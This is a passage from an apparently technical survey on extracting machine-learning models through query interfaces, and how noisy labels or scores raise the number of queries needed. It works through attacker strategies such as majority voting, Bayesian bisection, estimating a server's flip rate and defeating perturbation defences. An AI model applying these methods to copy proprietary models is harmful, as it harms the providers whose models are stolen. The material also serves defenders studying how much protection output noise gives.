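# Model extraction from noisy answers: how unreliable labels and scores change the number of queries an attacker needs

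## What an extraction attacker asks, and how the answers can be wrong

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can use it but cannot look inside it. Many companies offer models through a query interface, where a customer sends an input, such as the details of a loan application, and receives a prediction. The company keeps the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, secret. But each answer reveals a little about them, and an attacker who collects enough answers can build a model that behaves almost identically. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated such attacks against commercial services and listed reasons for wanting a copy. The attacker stops paying for each query, may learn something about the private data behind the model, and, if the model is a spam or fraud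 filter, can work out at leisure how to get past it.

Providers usually charge by the query, so the natural measure of an attack is the number of queries it takes. Much of the basic theory assumes that every answer is correct. In practice, an answer can be wrong because the provider deliberately makes it wrong or because the system is less reliable than it looks. The attacker then needs more queries, and the number of extra queries depends heavily on the kind of error.

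### The extraction experiment

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2020) define extraction precisely in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. They treat it as a case of active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labeled.

In the extraction experiment, a server holds the *target*, a model f\*. The attacker knows the class of models that f\* belongs to (all linear classifiers with 64 inputs, say) but not which member it is. In each round the attacker sends an input x and receives f\*(x). After at most q rounds the attacker outputs a *clone*, and the attack succeeds if the clone's error, by a measure agreed in advance, is at most ε. An attack works with q queries if, for every target in the class, it succeeds with probability at least 1−δ. The *query complexity* of an attack is the number of queries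 it needs, as a function of ε and δ.

The experiment compares the clone's answers with the target's, not with the correct labels. If the target misclassifies certain loan applications, a good clone misclassifies them too. A "wrong answer" is therefore one that differs from f\*(x), regardless of how accurate f\* is.

The assumption that the attacker knows the model class may not hold, but Tramèr and colleagues identified the class in a preliminary step for some targets of unknown type.

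### Inventing the questions

Active learning has two main settings. In one, the learner has a pool of unlabelled examples drawn from real data and may ask for labels only for those. In the other, *query synthesis*, the learner may make up any input and ask for its label (older papers call these requests "membership queries").

Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that query synthesis, in which the learner invents its own inputs, is the right description of extraction because an attacker may have no real data and has no reason to stick to realistic inputs. Invented inputs are a problem for human labellers, who can't say which digit a grey smear is meant to be, but a prediction server returns a label anyway. They also point out that any query-synthesis learner is already an extraction attack with the same query complexity. The attacker can run the learner against the server, so decades of learning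 theory apply directly to extraction.

An attacker who can invent query points can need far fewer labels than one who must choose from a fixed pool. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) illustrates this with straight-line classifiers in the plane. If n sample points lie along a convex curve, then for each point some line separates it from all the others. In the pool setting, a learner may ask only about the sample points, so it might have to try nearly all of them before finding the one that the line cuts off. Reaching error ε then takes on the order of 1/ε labels. A learner who may also ask about points off the curve can close in on the line by bisection, which takes only on the order of log(1/ε) labels. Judging a model's security by the pool setting would therefore badly overestimate it.

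Invented inputs follow no particular distribution, so the share of typical inputs the clone gets wrong is an awkward measure of error. A *halfspace* in d dimensions is a linear classifier that labels an input x by the sign of its inner product with a weight vector w. For halfspaces, a convenient alternative is the *geometric error*, which is the distance between the true and recovered weight vectors, both scaled to length one.

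### The cost when every answer is right

The simplest target is a threshold, a number θ between 0 and 1 such that every x above θ is labelled positive and every other x negative. The attacker can find θ by binary search, repeatedly querying the midpoint of the remaining interval and discarding the half that cannot contain θ. Shrinking the interval to width ε takes about log₂(1/ε) queries. This logarithmic growth favours the attacker, because a precision of one in ten thousand takes 14 queries and squaring it, to one in a hundred million, takes only 27.

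The same search works for a halfspace in two dimensions, but over directions on a circle. The unknown w is a direction, and each label rules out half of the remaining arc. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) shows that log₂(π/ε) queries are enough. Its method for d dimensions splits the problem into d−1 two-dimensional searches and combines the results, using on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries in total.

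A counting argument shows that no attack can do much better than that. The number of directions in d dimensions that lie at least ε apart grows roughly as (1/ε)^(d−1), and a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list of candidates. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) explain the same bound in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* by noting that describing a halfspace to accuracy ε takes about d·log(1/ε) bits, and each label supplies at most one.

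All this assumes *hard labels*, answers that give only the predicted class. Many interfaces also return a *score*, such as a class probability, and exact scores let an attacker extract the model with far fewer queries. For example, logistic regression is a standard linear model that outputs the probability 1/(1+e^−(w·x+b)). If the server returns the probability s, the attacker computes ln(s/(1−s)), which equals w·x+b. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d+1 unknowns (the d entries of w, plus b), so the attacker can solve for the model after d+1 suitably chosen queries. This number does not depend on the desired accuracy, because the error ε is zero up to the precision of the arithmetic.

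The obvious countermeasure is to withhold the scores. Tramèr and colleagues found that attackers could still extract models from labels alone, but needed up to 100 times as many queries for some model types.

Such clear baselines are scarce outside linear models. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes that the number of queries needed for complete extraction is unknown for many model classes. The effect of noise is easiest to measure for halfspaces, because the number of queries needed without noise is already known.

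### What one wrong answer does

Binary search cannot recover from a false answer. Suppose the threshold θ is 0.3 and the first query is x = 0.5. The correct answer is "positive", and the search should continue between 0 and 0.5. If the server returns "negative" instead, the search discards the lower half, which contains θ, and continues between 0.5 and 1. It queries 0.75, then 0.625, then 0.5625, and so on. These answers are all correct and all "positive", so each one lowers the upper end of the interval. After ten queries, nine of them answered correctly, the interval runs from 0.5 to about 0.501. The attacker's estimate of the threshold appears precise to about 0.001 but is wrong by 0.2, and further queries will not reduce that error.

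The search never goes back to a region it has discarded. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies the same procedure for any finite list of candidate models, in which each answer eliminates every candidate that disagrees with it. A single false answer therefore eliminates the true model. Chen and colleagues saw this happen in higher dimensions, and dropped one established method from their noisy tests because even a little noise made it discard the true separator.

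Even rare errors can matter. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, an attack that uses 900 queries has about a 59% chance of receiving at least one wrong answer. Attackers facing unreliable answers need a different algorithm, and the right one depends on the noise.

### Three questions about the noise

*Does the error change when the attacker asks again?* In Nowak's model every answer is a fresh random draw, even for a repeated query, so a majority vote over the repeats can recover the correct label. A *persistent error* comes back unchanged each time, so there is no point in asking the same question twice, as *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) observes. The attacker has to get any correction from other inputs, and Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman, in *Learning with Queries Corrupted by Classification Noise*, call persistent noise the "more stringent"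 model. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) analyses an intermediate case, in which earlier errors may help predict later ones, so repeated checks are not independent evidence.

Noise models differ in whether the error rate depends on the input. The *flip rate*, ρ, is the probability that a returned binary label is wrong. With *independent flips*, ρ is the same for every input, and errors are independent across answers, including answers to repeated queries. With *bounded noise*, ρ may vary from input to input but stays below a fixed limit under one half. *Boundary noise* has no such limit, and the flip rate climbs towards one half as the input approaches the decision boundary. *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* compares this case to the flip of a fair coin. At exactly one half, a label carries no information. This is a problem for an attacker who uses bisection,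 because bisection sends almost all of its queries close to the boundary.

*Is the answer a label or a score?* A label is right or wrong, while a score can be off by a little or a lot. The usual model adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the true score. An attacker can always turn a noisy score into a label by checking which side of a cut-off it falls on. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) does this inside a binary search, despite losing information. The conversion also turns fixed noise on the score into boundary noise on the label, because a small disturbance is enough to push a score across the cut-off when it is close.

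### Where the errors come from

Some errors are deliberate. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists perturbing the outputs among a provider's defences, alongside monitoring queries and restricting access. Perturbation also causes errors for ordinary users, and the average of these errors is called *utility loss*.

Rounding may be deliberate or just a matter of formatting. In the example given in *ES Attack* (2020), a probability of 0.2474 becomes 0.25.

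Other errors are unintentional. Systems that generate text commonly pick each word at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. The model's computation can also vary slightly between runs, because computers round after each addition and parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. Finally, a provider may replace the model without telling anyone. The attacker then has answers from two different models, and the older answers are wrong about the new one.

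| Source of error | If the attacker asks again | Where errors are likeliest | What they affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate perturbation | Fresh, unless the provider stores the noise or derives it from the input | Wherever the provider chooses | Labels or scores |
| Rounding | Same error | Scores lying far from a rounded value | Scores |
| Random sampling of outputs | Fresh | Inputs on which the model is nearly undecided | Labels and text |
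| Irreproducible computation | May change between runs | Near-ties between classes, if a label is to change | Scores in the last digits, labels rarely |
| Silent model update | Same error until the next update | Inputs on which the old and new models differ | Labels and scores |

Deliberate noise is the hardest to classify because a provider can design it to fit almost any row of the classification. A server that flips labels at random produces independent errors. If it also stores each flip and repeats it, the errors become persistent with no further loss of utility.

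### A larger bill, or one that grows faster

Noise can multiply the number of queries an attacker needs. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, show that when each answer is flipped independently with probability ρ, binary search over n positions takes log₂(n)/(1−H(ρ)) queries, up to smaller terms. H(ρ) is the binary entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the flips are, and it rises from 0 at ρ = 0 to 1 at ρ = ½. A flip rate of 10% multiplies the noise-free count by about 1.9, and a flip rate of 40% by about 34. The factor may be large, but it is the same at every level of precision, so squaring the precision, from n positions to n², still roughly doubles the number of queries.

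More seriously, noise can change how the number of queries grows, from log(1/ε) to a power of 1/ε. Suppose the flip rate at a small distance t from the threshold is ½−t. Once the search is within ε of the threshold, each answer is correct with probability of only about ½+ε. Telling a coin with that bias from a fair one takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. For a precision of one in ten thousand, the search therefore needs roughly a hundred million queries, compared with 14 without noise.

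Equation solving is similarly vulnerable to noise. With exact scores it takes d+1 queries regardless of ε, but averaging fresh noise of size σ down to an error of ε takes on the order of σ²/ε² repeats.

Even noise that is tiny on average can change how the number of queries grows. The halfspaces above all have boundaries through the origin. Diakonikolas and colleagues consider boundaries that may lie elsewhere, so one class can be rare, making up a share p of inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. With perfect answers, the attacker can find members of the rare class easily by querying points extremely far from the origin, then proceed as before. But such points have almost no probability under the Gaussian, so noise of exponentially small total weight can make the answers at all of them useless. The attacker then has to search among ordinary inputs, and needs nearly 1/p queries to see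 one example of the rare class. If p is about as small as the attacker's target error ε, that takes roughly 1/ε queries before the bisection can begin.

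## Theory: labels flipped independently at random

Noise is simplest to analyse when labels flip independently at a fixed rate ρ below one half. An attacker can overcome the flips by repeating each query many times. A better method tracks how likely each possible model is, and the number of queries it needs is within a constant factor of the information-theoretic minimum. With either method, as in binary search, the flips multiply the number of queries, but that number still grows logarithmically in 1/ε, or very nearly so.

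### Asking every question many times

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that an attacker can make any attack designed for noise-free answers tolerate flipped labels. The attacker runs the same attack, which uses q queries when every answer is right, but sends each query r times and acts on the majority label.

How large must r be? On average, (1−ρ)r of the r answers are right. The vote fails only if the number of right answers falls to r/2 or below, which is (½−ρ)r short of the average. A Chernoff bound, a standard estimate of how rarely a sum of independent random events strays far from its average, puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−r(½−ρ)²/2). The attack depends on q such votes, and the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances (the "union bound"), or q·e^(−r(½−ρ)²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives r = 8/(1−2ρ)² · ln(q/δ),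 so the whole attack takes

8/(1−2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ) queries.

If every vote is correct, the attack runs exactly as it would without noise and fails with probability at most δ. The overall failure probability is therefore at most 2δ.

The argument doesn't depend on halfspaces, so it also works for decision trees and any other class with a known query-synthesis attack. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that flipping labels at a constant rate is no defence, because the attacker can remove the noise by majority vote unless the rate is at least one half, at which point the server is useless to its customers. With many classes, the attacker may succeed even when the rate is above one half. If a server with ten classes gives the right one 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine, each wrong class appears less than 7% of the time, so the attacker can still find the right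 one by taking the most common answer.

The factor ln(q/δ) makes the number of queries grow slightly faster than it would without noise. For a halfspace, squaring the precision doubles q, which adds only ln 2, about 0.7, to the logarithm.

The constant 8 is larger than necessary. Chen and colleagues analyse the same voting scheme with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a tighter bound here, and reduce the constant to 2. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) analyses a scheme that uses fewer queries, in which the attacker repeats a query only until one label is far enough ahead. At ρ = 0.2, each answer multiplies the odds of the label it gives by (1−ρ)/ρ = 4, so a lead of five votes means odds of 1,024 to 1. The right label's lead grows by an average of 1−2ρ = 0.6 votes per query, so it takes about 8.3 queries to reach five.

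The table compares these schemes on a small task, finding a threshold among 10,000 positions with at most a 5% chance of failure when ρ = 0.2. Binary search needs 14 questions when every answer is correct.

| Method | Queries per question | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 14 |
| Majority vote, constant 8 | 126 | 1,764 |
| Majority vote, constant 2 | 32 | 448 |
| Majority vote, exact binomial probabilities | 17 | 238 |
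| Repeat until one label leads by five | about 8.3 on average | about 117 |
| Best possible search, leading terms only | varies | about 53 on average |

Most of the gap between 1,764 and 238 comes from loose inequalities rather than the attack itself. Closing the gap between 238 and 53 requires a different kind of search.

### Bayesian bisection

Majority voting discards information. It treats a vote of 9 to 8 the same as 17 to 0, and it settles each question before moving on to the next, even though later answers could help.

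Chen and colleagues avoid both kinds of waste in two dimensions, where the unknown weight vector w is a direction on a circle. The attacker starts with a uniform probability density over all directions. In each round it finds a line through the centre that splits the probability in half, and sends the query whose correct label would reveal which side contains w. It then multiplies the density by 2(1−ρ) on the side the answer indicates and by 2ρ on the other side. After enough rounds, it outputs the direction with the highest density.

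The multipliers come from Bayes' rule. Because the halves are equally likely, each label has probability ½ before the query. The label the attacker receives has probability 1−ρ if w is in the half it favours and ρ if w is in the other half. Dividing these by ½ gives the multipliers 2(1−ρ) and 2ρ. At ρ = 0 they are 2 and 0, which is ordinary bisection. At ρ = ½ both are 1, so the attacker learns nothing.

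Take ρ = 0.2, so that the multipliers are 1.6 and 0.4, and suppose that w points at 50°.

1. The attacker queries 90°, which asks whether w lies between 0° and 180°. The server truthfully answers yes. That half now holds 80% of the probability.
2. The halving line now runs from 90° to 270°. The attacker queries 0°, asking whether w lies within 90° of it. The right answer is yes, but the server flips it to no. The attacker multiplies the half that contains w by 0.4.
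3. The next halving line runs from 135° to 315°, and the attacker queries 45°. The server truthfully answers yes.

| Arc | Start | After answer 1 (true) | After answer 2 (false) | After answer 3 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°–90° (contains w) | 25% | 40% | 16% | 25.6% |
| 90°–135° | 12.5% | 20% | 32% | 51.2% |
| 135°–180° | 12.5% | 20% | 32% | 12.8% |
| 180°–270° | 25% | 10% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 270°–315° | 12.5% | 5% | 2% | 0.8% |
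| 315°–360° | 12.5% | 5% | 2% | 3.2% |

Ordinary bisection would now search only the arc from 90° to 135° and could never return to the rest of the circle. Here the false answer has given the wrong arc the largest share, but the quarter containing w still holds 25.6%. If the fourth answer is true, that share rises to 41% and the share of the neighbouring quarter, from 90° to 180°, falls from 64% to 50%, without the attacker ever having to work out which answer was false.

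There is a simple way to see how fast this works. An answer multiplies the density at the true direction by 2(1−ρ) with probability 1−ρ, and by 2ρ with probability ρ. The average gain in its base-2 logarithm is

(1−ρ)·log₂(2(1−ρ)) + ρ·log₂(2ρ) = 1−H(ρ),

where H is the binary entropy. At ρ = 0.2 this is 0.278 bits per answer. To narrow w down to an arc of width ε, the density there has to rise by a factor of about 1/ε, which should take about log₂(1/ε)/(1−H(ρ)) answers. This is only a heuristic, because it doesn't rule out a still higher peak somewhere else. Chen and colleagues deal with that possibility and prove that on the order of log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) queries are enough.

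With voting, their corresponding bound is log(1/ε)·(log log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)). The log log(1/ε) term hardly matters in practice, but it does matter that log(1/δ) is multiplied by log(1/ε). To make the risk of failure δ very small, a voting attacker needs extra queries at every step of the search, while a Bayesian attacker needs them only once.

After m answers, the density has at most 2m flat pieces, so the attacker can find the next halving line in about m steps.

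### From two dimensions to d

The same idea is hard to apply in higher dimensions, because a density over a sphere breaks into increasingly irregular pieces. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with *dimension coupling*, which uses only two-dimensional searches.

Suppose w = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The attacker first queries points in the plane of the first two axes. The labels there depend only on the projection of w onto that plane, so the search finds the projection's direction, (2, 1, 0)/√5. The attacker then searches the plane that contains this vector and the third axis. That plane contains w, which is √5/3 times this vector plus 2/3 times the third axis. In general, the attacker starts with d perpendicular axes and repeatedly replaces two of the remaining vectors with the result of a search in their plane. The one vector left after d−1 searches is the estimate of w.

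An error of ε in one search tilts every later plane built on its result, so those planes no longer contain exactly the right direction. Chen and colleagues show that one such error moves the best available direction by at most 5ε, of which 2ε comes from rescaling a vector to length one and 3ε from projecting onto the tilted plane. The errors of all the searches add up to at most 5ε(d−1), and their failure probabilities add up to at most δ(d−1).

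An attacker who wants a final error of ε must therefore run each search to an accuracy of ε/(5(d−1)), with a failure probability of δ/(d−1). Substituting these into the cost of one search and multiplying by d−1 gives a total on the order of

d·(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) + log d).

The main bound of Chen and colleagues, O(d(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))), leaves out a d·log d term. If ε is smaller than 1/d, the omission changes only the constant factor, but not negligibly. Without noise, a search in the plane to an accuracy of 1/10,000 takes 15 queries. With 64 dimensions, the guarantee requires each search to be 315 times more accurate, which takes 24 queries and raises the total for the 63 searches from 945 to 1,512. This requirement may be stricter than necessary, since the proof adds the errors as if they were all in the same direction.

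Dimension coupling covers only boundaries through the origin, but an attacker can handle an offset b by treating it as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, and then searching in d+1 dimensions. A query (x, z) with z above zero corresponds to the real input x/z. If z is negative, the attacker reverses the signs of the query and then of the label. When z is close to zero, the real input lies very far from the origin. The server flips labels there at the same rate as anywhere else, so independent flips do no special harm. Diakonikolas and colleagues, whose noise can remove all information from distant labels, offer another way to avoid the long search for a rare class. An attacker who already has a few random examples of that class, for instance from an existing dataset, needs only about d queries times a power of log(1/ε).

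### The fewest queries any attack can use

No algorithm can do much better than Bayesian bisection, because a noisy label carries too little information. Before an answer arrives, the attacker's uncertainty about it is at most one bit. Even an attacker who knew w exactly would still have H(ρ) bits of uncertainty about whether the server will flip the label. One answer can therefore provide at most 1−H(ρ) bits about w. This is the capacity of a binary symmetric channel, which flips each transmitted bit with probability ρ. The limit applies to every answer, whatever came before, so neither clever choice of queries nor unlimited computing power can raise it.

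As in the noise-free case, locating w to within ε takes about (d−1)·log₂(1/ε) bits. An attacker who may fail with probability δ can make do with a fraction 1−δ of them, by a standard result called Fano's inequality. The number of queries is then at least about

(1−δ)·(d−1)·log₂(1/ε) / (1−H(ρ)).

For 64 dimensions, ε = 1/10,000 and a small δ, this is about 840 queries without noise and about 29,000 at ρ = 0.4.

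When ρ is close to one half, 1−H(ρ) is approximately 0.72·(1−2ρ)², so the minimum number of queries grows as 1/(1−2ρ)². Halving the distance between ρ and one half quadruples it. Proposition 1 contains the same factor, so even crude voting exceeds the minimum by only a constant factor and the logarithm.

The minimum can also be used to check published guarantees. Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues gives explicit constants for the two-dimensional search. For a fixed δ and a very small ε, the dominant term amounts to 8/log₂(2(1−ρ)) queries per bit of precision. The minimum from the capacity argument is 1/(1−H(ρ)) queries per bit, apart from the factor 1−δ.

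| Flip rate ρ | Minimum queries per bit | Queries per bit in Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 9.4 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 11.8 |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 16.5 |
| 0.4 | 34.4 | 30.4 |
| 0.45 | 138 | 58 |

For flip rates of about 0.39 and above, the number of queries given by the theorem is too small for any algorithm to succeed, so the theorem's constants cannot be right in that range. The cause appears to be an error in the appendix, where the proof uses a Chernoff bound on the probability that the number of flips exceeds K times its average. The exponent should contain (K−1)², but the printed one contains K². When ρ is near one half, K is close to 1, so (K−1)² is much smaller than K².

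The theorem is best read as describing how the number of queries grows. For each fixed ρ, the number is proportional to log(1/ε) + log(1/δ), which agrees with what others have proved for noisy binary search. The printed constants are unsuitable for estimating how many queries an attack on a very noisy server would need.

### Noisy binary search

Bayesian bisection is much older than model extraction. In 1963 Horstein studied how to send a real number over a line that flips bits when the sender can see what the receiver gets. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes his scheme, in which the sender always transmits whether the number lies above or below the median of the receiver's current probability distribution. An attacker looking for a threshold takes the receiver's role in this scheme. The threshold is the message, the noise in the server's answers corresponds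 to the line's bit flips, and each query uses the line once. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) sets out this correspondence in detail and credits Shayevitz and Feder with proving Horstein's scheme optimal for communication.

Burnashev and Zigangirov analysed a version of the search in 1974, in Russian. Nowak notes that Karp and Kleinberg later arrived independently at a similar near-optimal procedure, and himself extended the idea from thresholds to general classes of models. According to Gu and Xu, the 1974 method finds a position among n, with failure probability δ, in an average of at most

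(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1−ρ)/ρ)) / (1−H(ρ)) queries.

This matches the capacity limit when δ is small but not extremely small. If δ shrinks as fast as 1/n, a gap opens between the two. Gu and Xu closed it by proving matching upper and lower bounds, up to smaller terms, of

(1−δ)·log₂ n / (1−H(ρ)) + 2·log₂(1/δ) / ((1−2ρ)·log₂((1−ρ)/ρ)).

The first part is the number of queries needed to find the position. The second is the number needed to confirm it, which equals the number of queries used when two comparisons are repeated until the chance of error is about δ. Two comparisons are expected because the attacker has to confirm that the threshold lies above one position and below the next. For 10,000 positions, ρ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the two parts are about 45 and 7 queries, and their total before rounding gives the 53 in the table of voting schemes. Reducing δ to one in a million raises the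 total to only about 81.

*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) explains where the factor 1−δ comes from. An attacker who is allowed to fail with probability δ can give up before making any queries almost that often, which reduces the average number of queries by nearly a fraction δ. This doesn't help an attacker who needs the model on a particular attempt.

The same paper deals with a server that treats the two classes differently. Suppose it answers "positive" for half of the truly positive inputs and for 10% of the truly negative ones. Each answer on the positive side is then a coin flip, but positive answers are still more common there than on the negative side, so the attacker can search for the point where their rate passes 30%. The information limit is the capacity of an asymmetric channel, which for these rates is about 0.15 bits per answer, or roughly seven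 queries per bit. A flip rate of one half on one side of the boundary therefore does not stop an attack, provided that the other side is more reliable.

### Flip rates that vary below a limit

Under bounded noise, the flip rate can vary with the input, up to a limit η below one half. Voting still works because Proposition 1 uses only the largest flip rate. Other methods can fail, such as a simple averaging algorithm that adds up random query points, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, and takes the direction of the sum. If all labels flip at the same rate, the sum gets shorter but keeps its direction. If they flip more often on one side, the direction can change, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the method loses its guarantee.

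Nowak's algorithm tolerates bounded noise. It resembles Bayesian bisection but keeps weights on a finite list of N candidate models and, after each answer, reduces the weight of those that disagree. It assumes a flip rate β, which only has to exceed the true rate on every input. The chance of picking the wrong candidate after n queries is at most N·e^(−λn), where λ depends on β and on the largest true flip rate. For halfspaces, a list dense enough to contain a model within ε of the truth has log N proportional to d·log(1/ε), and the number of queries is of the same order. However, the algorithm's running time is polynomial in N, which grows exponentially with d. Dimension coupling needs more queries, because of the extra log d, but an ordinary computer can carry out its search.

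*Revisiting Perceptron* (Yan and Zhang, 2017) gives a fast algorithm for bounded noise and a nearly matching lower bound. The learner receives a stream of points drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere and chooses which ones to have labeled, but it cannot create its own inputs. Error is the share of such points that the clone gets wrong, which equals the angle between the true and recovered weight vectors divided by π.

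The learner works in about log₂(1/ε) stages and tries to halve the angle in each. Within a stage, it asks only about points in a thin band at a small distance from its current boundary. When a label disagrees with the current guess, the learner reflects the guess in the plane perpendicular to that point; otherwise it keeps the guess. Flipped labels cause some reflections that make the guess worse, but true labels outnumber false ones, so the angle shrinks on average. Each stage uses on the order of d/(1−2η)² labels, times logarithmic factors, which is enough to make the average progress reliable.

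Altogether the algorithm uses about d/(1−2η)²·ln(1/ε) labels, again apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Yan and Zhang prove that every learner in their setting needs at least on the order of

d·log(1/ε)/(1−2η)² + η·log(1/δ)/(1−2η)² labels.

Earlier fast algorithms that used few labels did much worse. One worked only for flip rates up to 1.8 in a million, and another needed a number of labels that grew as d raised to a power of order 1/(1−2η)⁴.

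Their results carry over to extraction quite well. An attacker can generate random points on a sphere for free and submit only the ones the algorithm selects, so the number of labels becomes the number of paid queries. The algorithm draws about d/((1−2η)³ε) points in all and discards most of them, so the restriction to random points only adds computing time. For the lower bound, a server that flips every label at rate η is a special case of bounded noise, so the capacity argument also gives the first term for attackers who invent their inputs. Varying the flip rate below a fixed limit therefore doesn't make the number of queries grow faster than a constant rate does. This conclusion doesn't extend to a flip rate that rises to one half at the boundary.

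### When the extra logarithm cannot be avoided

Bayesian bisection removes the logarithmic factor that voting adds. Whether an attacker can always remove it depends on how closely the answers are related.

Gu, Li and Xu (2026), in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*, study a general version of the question. An algorithm must compute a yes-or-no function f of a hidden string of n bits. It can query any bit any number of times, but each answer is flipped with a fixed probability. If the algorithm needs R queries when the answers are exact, voting needs on the order of R·log R when they are noisy. This is the best possible for some functions but more than necessary for others.

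Voting is the best possible method for computing parity (whether the number of ones is odd). A mistake about any single bit reverses the result, so the algorithm has to determine all n bits reliably, which takes on the order of n·log n queries. On the order of n queries are enough to compute OR (whether the string contains at least one 1). The algorithm can check each bit a few times, drop those that look like zeros, and keep querying only the rest, whose number shrinks quickly.

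Gu and colleagues prove that, for every such function, any algorithm needs at least on the order of I(f)·log I(f) noisy queries. Here I(f) is the total influence, the number of bits in a string that would each change the result if flipped alone, averaged over all possible strings. For parity, I(f) is n, which recovers the n·log n bound. For OR, I(f) is close to zero, because a typical string contains many ones and no single bit matters, so the bound is weak. Before this result, the only lower bound that applied to every function was the trivial one, that at least as many noisy queries are needed as exact ones.

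If the target is a table of n unrelated labels, anyone with an exact copy could compute its parity. Making an exact copy must therefore take on the order of n·log n queries, and voting is essentially optimal. An attacker who accepts a small fixed share of wrong entries can avoid the logarithmic factor by repeating each query a fixed number of times. By contrast, a halfspace's labels all depend on the same d weights, so each new answer helps to correct earlier ones.

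Most model classes lie between these extremes, and for many of them even the number of queries needed without noise is not yet known. Wang and Dughmi conjecture a criterion for when attackers who invent queries can achieve logarithmic growth, but they do not prove it or consider noise. They also give a simple class for which such growth is impossible, models that label an interval of the line positive and everything else negative. Extracting such a model takes on the order of 1/ε queries, because the interval may be short and the attacker has to search for it. By Proposition 1, independent flips still add at most a constant and a logarithm to the noise-free number of queries, whatever it is.

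### Estimating the flip rate

The attacker may not know ρ. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that dimension coupling assumes ρ is known, and an attacker who uses voting also needs at least an upper bound on ρ to choose how many times to repeat each query.

Fortunately for the attacker, the server gives ρ away. If the attacker sends the same query twice, the answers disagree when the server flips exactly one of them, which happens with probability D = 2ρ(1−ρ). The attacker doesn't need to know the right label. It sends many queries twice, takes the share of disagreeing pairs as an estimate of D, and solves for the flip rate:

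ρ = (1 − √(1−2D))/2.

The attacker can ignore the equation's other solution, which is above one half. Since 1−2D equals (1−2ρ)², the attacker can also use the disagreement rate to directly calculate the factor that governs how many queries the attack needs.

If 32% of pairs disagree, ρ is 0.2. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.012, but it rises to about 0.04 at ρ = 0.4 because D hardly changes with ρ near ½. An attacker needs on the order of 1/(1−2ρ)⁴ pairs just to distinguish D from ½. If the server is very noisy, the attacker does better to send one query many times and count how often the less common label appears, since on the order of 1/(1−2ρ)² answers are then enough to distinguish ρ from ½. Pairs spread over many inputs can show whether the flip rate varies across the input space.

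The attacker's estimate of the flip rate need not be exact, but guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. If the true rate is ρ and the attacker runs Bayesian bisection with an assumed rate β, the average gain at the true direction is (1−ρ)·log₂(2(1−β)) + ρ·log₂(2β) bits per answer. When ρ is 0.2, assuming the correct rate gives a gain of 0.278. Assuming 0.3 lowers it by 13%, to 0.241, while assuming 0.05 lowers it to 0.076 and assuming 0.01 makes it negative. An attacker who assumes too low a rate reduces the weight on the true direction too much after each false answer. Nowak's guarantee likewise requires the assumed rate to exceed the true one.

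Estimating ρ does not change how the total number of queries grows. The number of test queries depends on ρ and not on ε, so an attacker who wants a more precise clone does not have to measure the noise more precisely. But the method works only if the server flips labels independently each time a query is repeated. If the server repeats its errors, the two answers in every pair agree, and the estimate of ρ is zero no matter how many labels are wrong.

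## Theory: labels least reliable near the decision boundary

A server can deliberately add noise to its labels near the decision boundary. Ordinary users seldom send borderline inputs, so the errors mainly affect attackers who use bisection to locate the boundary. In the most natural case, the number of queries needed to copy the model to within error ε then grows as 1/ε², but a rough copy still takes few queries.

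### A new classifier for every answer

*Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2014) proposed such a defence for linear classifiers. As Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe it, the owner trains a Gaussian distribution over weight vectors instead of a single vector, choosing its mean and covariance so that any classifier drawn from it predicts accurately. The server draws a new classifier for every query and returns that classifier's label.

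The flip rate is easy to derive if the Gaussian has the same spread τ in every direction and its mean is the true unit vector w. Let x be a query of length one at distance t from the boundary, so that its true score is t or −t. The drawn classifier's score is the true score plus τξ, where ξ is a standard normal variable. The label flips when τξ pushes the score past zero, which happens with probability

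ρ(t) = Φ(−t/τ) ≈ ½ − t/(√(2π)·τ) for small t,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The approximation holds because the bell curve is nearly flat at its centre, where its height is 1/√(2π).

The table gives flip rates for τ = 0.01. The last column shows 1/(1−2ρ)², the factor that governs how many times an attacker must repeat a query to learn its true label.

| Distance from the boundary | Flip rate | 1/(1−2ρ)² |
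|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 15.9% | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 46.0% | 158 |
| 0.0001 | 49.6% | 15,700 |

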